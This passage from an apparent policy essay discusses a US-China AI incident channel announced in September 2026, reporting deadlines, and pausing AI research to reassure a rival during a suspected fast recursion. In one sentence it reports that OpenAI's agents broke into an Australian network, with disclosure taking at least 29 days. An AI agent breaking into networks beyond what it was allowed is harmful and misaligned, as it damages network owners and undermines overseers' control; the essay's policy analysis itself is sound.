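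A channel for incidents requires much less access. The United States announced one, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The arrangement was still at an early stage, with the next exchange due by November.

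Such a channel would be most useful after a visible incident. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian one, a prompt explanation could stop China from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australians. In a fast recursion, a delay that long would use up most of the warning time, so the channel would need reporting deadlines.

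A government suspected of running a recursion would deny it whether or not it was true, so a call from its rival would do little to settle the question. The denial would be more credible if the government let inspectors in or paused the suspicious work for a few days. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to shut down high-stakes AI research experiments. A government with that power could offer a pause when its rival called, and the rival could use those days to look again before deciding whether to strike.
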